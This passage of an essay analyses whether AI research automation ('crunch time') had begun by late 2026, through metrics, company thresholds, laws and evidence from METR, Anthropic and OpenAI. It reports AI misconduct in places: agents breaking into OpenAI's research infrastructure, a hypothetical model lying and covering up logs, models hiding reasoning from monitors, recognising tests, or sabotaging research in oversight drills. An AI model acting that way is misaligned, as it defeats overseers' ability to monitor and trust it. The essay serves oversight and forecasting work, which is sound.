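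Yudkowsky also argued that people can always explain away an AI achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. AI's first impressive achievements will tend to be on the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated, so a sceptic can say each time that the task was easy after all.

He doubted that people who confidently forecast a distant AGI were relying on any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers in which those asked one version of a question put full automation 44 years away, while those asked a similar version put it 121 years away. A commenter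 on the essay suggested a simpler reason for that gap. The researchers who gave the later date had first answered a series of questions about particular jobs, and each answer may have pushed the next one later.

Another commenter pointed out that a well-reasoned forecast can stay the same right up to the event. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery, experts' forecasts can't serve as an alarm.

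Crunch time is less like the die, because a company can measure how much of its research AI does and track whether that share is rising. Fermi's case also supports this distinction. By Yudkowsky's own account, three months before Fermi achieved a chain reaction, he no longer thought it was decades away, because by then he knew everything the project knew. Only people inside the project could see the signs. For crunch time, the harder problem may be getting knowledge of the signs out of the companies and persuading others to act on it.

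One reader of the essay thought training might help, since people respond to fire alarms partly because schools hold drills. Another suggested asking researchers in advance what sign would convince them, and a third would also ask how much warning that sign would give. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about such plans. He argued that institutions that handle a problem badly now will not start handling it well when a sign appears, and that people able to respond well to a future sign have probably already started work.

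### From the earliest evidence to the clearest

The table describes how six kinds of evidence might look around the opening of crunch time. The entries are rough expectations and not forecasts.

| Evidence | A year before | At the opening | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Rise fast, and testers keep replacing the tests | At the ceiling on most research tests | Tell outsiders little |
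| Time horizons | Days or weeks | Months, which is too long to measure well | Too long to measure |
| Controlled trials | AI working with people beats AI alone on long projects | AI alone does nearly as well on most projects | People add little or nothing |
| Code changes that AI both writes and reviews | A growing minority | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Authority given to AI | AI proposes experiments and people approve them | AI starts most experiments, and people approve the largest | People set only broad goals |
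| Rate of research progress | Slightly above the old trend | Faster, but with little data to prove it | Several times the old rate |

Benchmark scores are the earliest sign, but they convince the fewest people. OpenAI built its GDPval test from realistic tasks in many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, models matched the experts soon after the test's release, while AI's effect on the economy remained small. Cotra expects models to reach the ceiling of each generation of tests in turn. Even perfect scores on the tests of late 2025 would not have convinced her that an AI could take over the world, so she doubts that benchmarks alone will lead anyone to raise the alarm.

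METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours of skilled work, but it is also limited by the tasks METR has available. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she noted that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long accurately. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

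Controlled trials test whether AI helps people with real work. In METR's first such trial, in 2025, software developers took longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. Cotra didn't expect that result to last, but it was a good reason not to infer speed-ups from benchmarks. Trials take months, however, so companies may have replaced the models tested by the time the results are out. Trials also need people willing to work without AI. Cotra would like companies to give new internal tools to some teams before others and compare how much the teams get done.

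Cotra would rather know what share of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed than what share of code it wrote, which is the figure company leaders like to announce. Her reason is that human review limits how fast a company can go. If AI writes 1,000 changes a day and each takes a person 15 minutes to check, the company needs about 31 full-time reviewers. At 10,000 changes a day, it needs more than 300 unless AI does the checking. A rising share of changes written and reviewed by AI could mean that AI has become more reliable, or only that the company is in a hurry.

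The authority companies give to AI matters for the same reason. When AI only writes the code, people still have to decide which experiments get chips. A company that lets AI make that decision has removed this limit.

The observed rate of research progress is, in Cotra's words, a "very late but also very clear signal". If a company needs three new models to distinguish a faster trend from luck, and each takes two months, it will be sure only after six months, halfway through a twelve-month crunch time. AI's share of code review and its authority inside companies are therefore probably the best compromise, because they are closer than any test score to the condition that defines the start of the period, and they change before faster progress is obvious.

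### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, how that affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI's skill at tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas | Companies and outside testers | Real research is messier |
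| Team comparisons | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams perform | Companies and outside researchers | Expensive, and depends on the people and tasks chosen |
| Oversight drills | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | Doesn't show whether AI would do so unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies such as deception and cheating | Companies and outside testers | Models increasingly recognise tests |
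| Computing efficiency | The fall in computation needed for a given score | Companies, and partly outsiders | Gains may have causes other than AI |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | Companies, with outside help on design | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Major decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Companies, with outside help on design | Staff may understate it |
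| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, directing AI and checking its work | Companies, with tracking software | Threatens privacy and misses mental effort |
| Defects | Errors in AI's work, and how closely people had checked it | Companies | Some errors appear late or never |
| Subversion incidents | AI's attempts to undermine real research | Companies | AI may hide them |
| Research staff | Numbers, seniority and performance | Companies, and partly outsiders | Numbers may rise until automation is nearly complete |
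| Use of computing power | The division between training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Companies, and roughly outsiders | Customer demand also changes it |
| Computing's share of spending | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Companies | Chip prices also change it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

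Any one of these figures can mislead. For instance, if a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, computing's share is 75%. If chips then become 50% more expensive and the company buys just as many, the share rises to 82% with no change in automation.

Signs are more informative in combination. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if AI took a larger part in major decisions while the defects in its work increased. Comparing teams could also show that capabilities are arriving in a bad order. For example, if AI makes the people who build stronger models four times as productive but safety researchers only one and a half times as productive, safety work is falling behind.

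Most of the 14 metrics record automation that has already happened. They might also barely change at the most important moment. If choosing research directions were the last task left to people, automating it would raise the measured share of automated tasks only slightly but could make progress far faster.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and one that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. Outsiders can check some of the figures, for example by estimating staff numbers from professional networking sites and computing use from spending. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, such as subversion incidents and AI's part in major decisions, perhaps combining figures from across the industry.

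### Milestones

Milestones give people specific events to forecast within a gradual trend. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research at the leading company would be fully automated by the end of the year. She counted it as fully automated only if dismissing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%. She gave 5% to AI that beats the best human expert in every field at a similar cost, 2.5% to an AI population that could survive without people, and 0.5% to a loss of control that even the US military could not reverse.

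Later in 2026 she described a sequence of milestones in Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", AI could make at least some progress without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. The figures below are invented, with the company's normal rate of progress set at 100.

| Milestone | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
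|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 29 |
| Full automation, by the 25% test | 76 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 5 |

Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and would not have been very surprised if it already had. She thought parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy less than a year after that. Adequacy would be the earliest warning, but people would probably miss it, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

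Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, chose a milestone that is easier to reach than parity. They count most research as automated once losing AI would reduce a company's productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. They also define a second threshold, at which AI could improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. They intend both thresholds as aids to communication rather than triggers for action, because most of the necessary precautions take more than two years to prepare.

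A company could get some idea of which milestone it has reached, without dismissing its staff, by giving one team a month's holiday and letting AI continue the team's project. This would slightly overstate what the AI can do alone if colleagues on other teams helped it, but the company could repeat the test every few months and publish the results.

### Why Cotra wants a fixed schedule

Companies usually publish test results when they release a model. Cotra thinks this misses the main danger, since a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. She wants companies to report their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, for instance every three months.

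In the invented timeline, the company finishes a much stronger model in July 2030 but does not release it. Outsiders would learn nothing about the model from reports tied to releases. With a quarterly report at the end of September, they would see its scores about three months before the leak in January 2031 and nearly a year before superintelligence.

Cotra would add figures on code review, internal trials, AI's decision-making authority and the most worrying safety incidents, such as a model that lied about something important and covered up the logs. Companies have reasons to resist, since evidence of very fast progress would encourage rivals to copy them, evidence of slow progress would disappoint investors, and safety incidents are embarrassing. An independent body could publish industry averages instead of each company's figures, but with so few leading companies, people could still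 guess whose figures were whose.

Wiblin suggested that companies might be more willing to give the data to a government agency that kept it secret. Cotra thought this would be better than nothing but probably much worse than publishing the data. An agency with ten or even fifty people working on it would struggle to interpret unfamiliar evidence quickly and confidently enough to raise the alarm. If the data were public, many researchers could analyse it and argue about which figures mattered. She thought it would be especially powerful if a known sceptic such as Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind.

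Publishing the figures is also the best available answer to Yudkowsky. A secret report might warn a few officials, but each would risk looking foolish by acting on it. Published figures at least let everyone know that everyone else has seen them. People could still disagree about what the figures mean, so they would have to say beforehand which result would make them act. Rumours are even weaker grounds for action than secret reports. Cotra says that people in San Francisco often hear early what AI companies are doing, but that governments can't base costly decisions on gossip from parties.

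### The companies' own thresholds

Several AI companies have said in advance which capabilities would make them take stronger precautions. These thresholds are the closest thing to a planned warning sign for automated research.

| Framework | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Goals for security, monitoring and alignment testing, and published risk reports with outside review |
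| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as a capable engineering assistant for every researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | AI fully automates AI research, or makes it about five times as fast for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

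AI would probably reach OpenAI's "High" threshold well before crunch time. To meet it, a model must help as much as giving every researcher “a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant” would have helped in 2024. A company could cross that threshold while people still did much of the research.

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is closer to Cotra's opening condition. A model meets it if it could “fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers” at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if it saw or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due to automation and seemed likely to lead to further acceleration.

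Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Growth of 27-fold would be only one and a half times the normal rate. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April because some readers thought that doubling its researchers' productivity would be enough, which is much easier to achieve.

Crossing the threshold would not by itself make Anthropic pause. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if its rivals don't. It promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Cotra expects the leading companies to be close together when crunch time begins. If they are, this promise would not apply.

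These alarms also depend on the judgement of the companies that would have to respond to them. In February, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. If staff disagree about whether the threshold has been met, the people who decide have a commercial interest in the outcome. Outside review helps, but until Anthropic judges that a model has crossed the threshold, its policy requires such review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it.

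### What companies must disclose about internal models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk of a model “circumventing oversight mechanisms” (quoted by Chan and colleagues). They must also send summaries of these risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

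New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach. But it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal models. Its rules for the most capable models require developers to assess risks from development as well as use, but most duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. The act's preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may fall outside these rules if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether a model that designs the company's next product is essential to that product.

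None of these laws requires a company to publish how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is progressing. A company could therefore obey all three without telling the public that crunch time had begun. Government testing has had a similar gap. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the American and British AI institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track those that companies were using internally.

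Anthropic's voluntary policy goes further than these laws in one respect. It commits the company to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed. In the invented timeline, the public could learn of the risk in August 2030, five months before the leak, if the company recognised it as soon as it had the model.

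### False alarms and missed ones

A hypothetical foundation has $1 billion reserved for AI labour and sees an early sign, perhaps a jump in the share of code that AI both writes and reviews. If crunch time has begun and the foundation spends everything now, it gets 10 units of useful safety work. If it waits for clear evidence of faster progress, it gets only 4, because by then less time remains and AI labour costs more. If the sign is false and the foundation spends everything, it gets 1 unit and has nothing left for the real crunch time. If it waits, it keeps the money and eventually gets 4 units.

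On these invented figures, spending everything is better than waiting if the chance that crunch time has begun is above one in three. Before seeing the sign, the foundation put that chance at 10%. Suppose the sign appears 80% of the time when crunch time has begun and 20% of the time when it has not. Seeing it raises the chance to 31%, slightly too low to justify spending everything. If the sign appeared only 10% of the time when crunch time had not begun, seeing it would raise the chance to 47%, and the foundation should spend everything.

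A second sign of the same quality would raise the chance from 31% to 64%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both signs come from one company's account of its own progress, the second may add almost no information, so it is useful to collect several kinds of evidence from different sources.

The foundation could also spend part of the money. Suppose it spends the first $200 million on the most valuable projects, and that these alone provide 5 of the 10 units if crunch time has begun.

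| Response to the sign | If crunch time has begun | If it has not | Average at a 31% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything | 10 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Wait for clear evidence | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Spend $200 million and wait with the rest | 7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Spending part of the money is best in this case because the first projects are worth much more than the last. Spending only part would make less sense for a foundation with only one large project to fund, such as a data centre that is useless until complete.

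The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. A government that halted AI development on a false sign would lose far more than a foundation that funded some projects too early, and companies might resist its next attempt. The government could reasonably demand stronger evidence before ordering a halt but still act on weak evidence when the response would do little harm if the sign proved false, such as sending inspectors.

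Each regular report also creates a new chance for a false alarm. If a sign has a 20% chance of appearing falsely each quarter, there is an 83% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. After two or three false alarms, a board of trustees may ignore a real sign. The foundation can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how much to spend in response to each sign and accepting that it will occasionally spend money on a false alarm.

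Fear of embarrassment can also make people wait longer to act than their own probability estimates justify. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that everyone else shared their estimate and thought it right to act on it. If acting would then feel easy, the hesitation comes from worry about what others will think rather than doubt about the evidence.

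## What the signs show in late 2026

AI became much better at long tasks during 2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. How much this reveals about the critical period depends on how closely such tests resemble AI companies' research.

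### What a 27-hour horizon means

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, then fits a curve that relates the time they need to an AI's chance of success. A 27-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people about 27 hours, not to how long AI works alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it can complete.

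METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it added longer ones, which means the figures for 2025 and 2026 are not fully comparable. Taken at face value, they show the horizon rising from one hour to 27 in twenty months. That is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little faster than the average. The 27-hour horizon already exceeds the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year.

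The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

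Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but all growth since March 2025 has been above that range.

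METR also tested AI on tasks that require judgement, and it did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing research directions and doing conceptual work on alignment both depend on this kind of judgement, so a 27-hour horizon in programming is a poor guide to how well AI can do either.

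### Success at real research tasks

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, gives the success rates of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) on work its own researchers gave them, for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates made by drawing a curve like METR's through those rates, taking three and six hours as the typical task lengths.

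| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which agents succeed half the time | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He concludes that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

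The table supports Naam on reliability, since the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time has hardly changed. But the length at which they succeed half the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. That length is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's testers are new to each task and a company's researchers know their projects well. Naam says the difference in speed between these two groups was estimated at up to tenfold.

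An agent that succeeds half the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. A researcher can start four attempts at a three-hour task and keep one that works. This doesn't help with a decision that someone has to get right the first time, such as whether to begin a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do.

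### Why faster tasks may not mean faster research

Controlled trials have found smaller gains than test scores would suggest. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

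In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up to its first trial. Returning programmers needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which made the trial less informative.

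Several differences between tests and jobs help explain these results. METR's test tasks need no background knowledge, and a computer can score them, but real code also has to be easy to maintain and acceptable to colleagues. METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the test tasks involve no cooperation with others and rarely punish mistakes.

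Large gains for individuals can produce much smaller gains for a company. Staff at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from informal polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even if the estimate were accurate for half of the company's work, the company would move only 1.8 times as fast if the other half went no faster.

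The amount of code a company writes can be misleading for the same reason. Kwa, a METR researcher, treats work other than coding as a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of everyone's time, faster coding could at most double useful output. If the company produced eight times as much code, most of the extra code would go to less important things, such as trying more ideas without finding good ones more often. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with parts of the analysis.

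### Has progress accelerated?

The most direct evidence on the rate of progress comes from inside Anthropic. Between August and October, four METR researchers examined the company's data on unreleased models, computing and staff productivity, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

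Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising as it added newer models to the calculation. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later report on Haiku 5.5. METR included further unreleased models and got 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

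These figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models now gain about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before October 2025. Epoch AI had already reported that progress across the industry sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Nearly all of METR's comparison period comes after that change, so METR was not just measuring the earlier acceleration again.

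OpenAI's progress looks much steadier. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 for the industry since late 2024, according to a Russian account of OpenAI's November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two companies' indices may not be equivalent, but OpenAI's rate is only about a sixth higher than Epoch's estimate, far short of a doubling.

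Naam suggests that Anthropic may have sped up partly because it was catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure very uncertain.

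The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. This matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger model may not happen again soon, while a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development would continue.

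METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help rivals go faster and so worsen the risks METR worries about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one for withholding results, such as how much faster each kind of work has become.

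### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has met that goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

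OpenAI both wrote this definition and judged the result. Its own data show that the intern still needs direction. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

Researchers still rely heavily on these agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent. Attendance fell at the office hours some teams held to help colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

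People still supply most of the important ideas, but this may be changing. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the researchers who did the main training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some of them developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

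OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power. Clymer and colleagues set their milestone at half the staff, so by the researchers' own estimate OpenAI is close to it but has not reached it.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI seems to have met its "High" threshold for AI research. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. The "Critical" threshold still looks far off, because people lead the research and progress on the company's index is nowhere near five times as fast.

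Anthropic's case is much closer, because METR's central estimate is almost exactly the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, and METR sees a significant risk of faster acceleration ahead. But the threshold also requires the doubling to be plausibly due to automation. If AI is responsible for 80% of the speed-up, AI alone has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. By late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) had linked to a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic warned that it was "very close" to AI that builds itself. The evidence is now so close to the threshold that whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on how the company interprets words such as "plausibly".

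Outside reviews give some reason not to leave that judgement to the company. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The argument relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before replacing researchers. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and said the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

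### Low risk because of limited capability

On 20 October METR published a separate review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher.

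Risk can therefore be low either before the acute risk period, because nobody can yet build AI that could destroy the world, or after it, because someone has made sure that nobody can. METR's reasons for finding low risk are of the first kind, so they don't support the idea that the period is ending or that people have found a way to end it.

Those reasons also stop applying as models improve. Risk could stay low as capability rose if developers had shown that their models were aligned, but when limited capability is the main protection, each new model weakens it. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold in the five months since July. By October, Anthropic had finished training several models that it had not released.

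Events at OpenAI raise the same concern. In July, the company's agents broke into its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down part of its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he expects models' written reasoning to become less useful for spotting misbehaviour, because models are learning to control what they write and to think without writing.

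OpenAI's figures also show that keeping AI inside the useful window may be hard. In August the company moved its Astra models into more secure systems because of their possible cyber abilities. Within a week, the number of chips working on Astra had fallen by 59% in the training that OpenAI analysed. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. That may be harmless if the other models are weaker, but restricting one dangerous model does little to slow a company down.

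### Has society woken up?

In the update of Davidson's model, crunch time begins when powerful people realise how much money AI could make. This moment corresponds to AI being able to do 20% of AI research tasks and 6% of the economy's tasks. AI can probably do more than 20% of AI research tasks at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has directly measured whether it can do 6% of the economy's tasks.

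Powerful people are paying attention. Anthropic's stock market debut was expected to be among the largest ever. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. The poll is weaker evidence of this kind of awakening, because people can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to be worth trillions.

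The economy shows little sign of a transformation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Even if AI caused all of that growth, it would be far below the 19% a year in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

Christiano now fears much faster change than he once expected. In November he told an audience there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and notes that such short forecasts are outliers even among people who worry about AI. If either happened, AI would have become catastrophic before it had much effect on economic growth, as Yudkowsky predicted in their debate.

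Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research during 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return that year. These forecasts rest heavily on METR's study of one company, and most of the study's evidence is secret.

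### The verdict under each definition

The table applies each definition to the evidence available in early December 2026. Verdicts marked "inferred" are the author's. The other two verdicts come from the sources. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still lead their research, and Ord himself dated the start of the time of perils.

| Definition | Has the period opened? | Main evidence | What would change the verdict |
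|---|---|---|---|
| Acute risk period, if someone must already have AGI that could destroy the world | No (inferred) | METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models low because their capabilities were limited | A model that testers think people could not stop |
| Acute risk period, if someone could build such AGI within a year | Undecided (inferred) | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but forecasters disagree about 2027 | Another doubling would suggest yes, and a lasting shortage of chips or ideas would suggest no |
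| Crunch time, Cotra's main usage | No | People supply most key ideas, and agents fail at over half of two- to four-hour tasks | A research team takes a month off and its project slows by less than 25% |
| Crunch time, Cotra's looser usage | Yes (inferred) | AI does 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision | An audit finding that most of this is routine work with little effect on progress |
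| Crunch time, if it starts when AI speeds up research | Probably at Anthropic, undecided elsewhere (inferred) | A 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, but little change at OpenAI | Similar outside studies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Crunch time, update of Davidson's model | Probably (inferred) | Very large investment, and AI able to do over 20% of AI research tasks | Investors withdraw because they no longer expect AI to transform the economy |
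| "Early crunch time" | Undecided, and may already have ended (inferred) | OpenAI restricted Astra in August over possible critical cyber abilities, when staff were already using it | Agreement on whether careless use of Astra could have caused a catastrophe |
| Useful window | Yes for cyber defence, undecided for alignment research (inferred) | AI finds software flaws and reduces measurable faults in models, but judges conceptual work poorly | AI research plans that experts rate as highly as their own, or a model with a realistic chance of taking over |
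| Point of no return | Not yet for governments, and different for each group (inferred) | Governments can still close data centres and demand the evidence Anthropic withheld | A government tries to restrict AI and finds that it can't |
| Most influential time | Undecided (inferred) | No measurement compares people's influence today with that of people in later centuries | Good evidence that our successors will know more but be able to change less |
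| Time of perils | Yes, since July 1945 | The first atomic test | Existential risk falls to a very low level and stays there |
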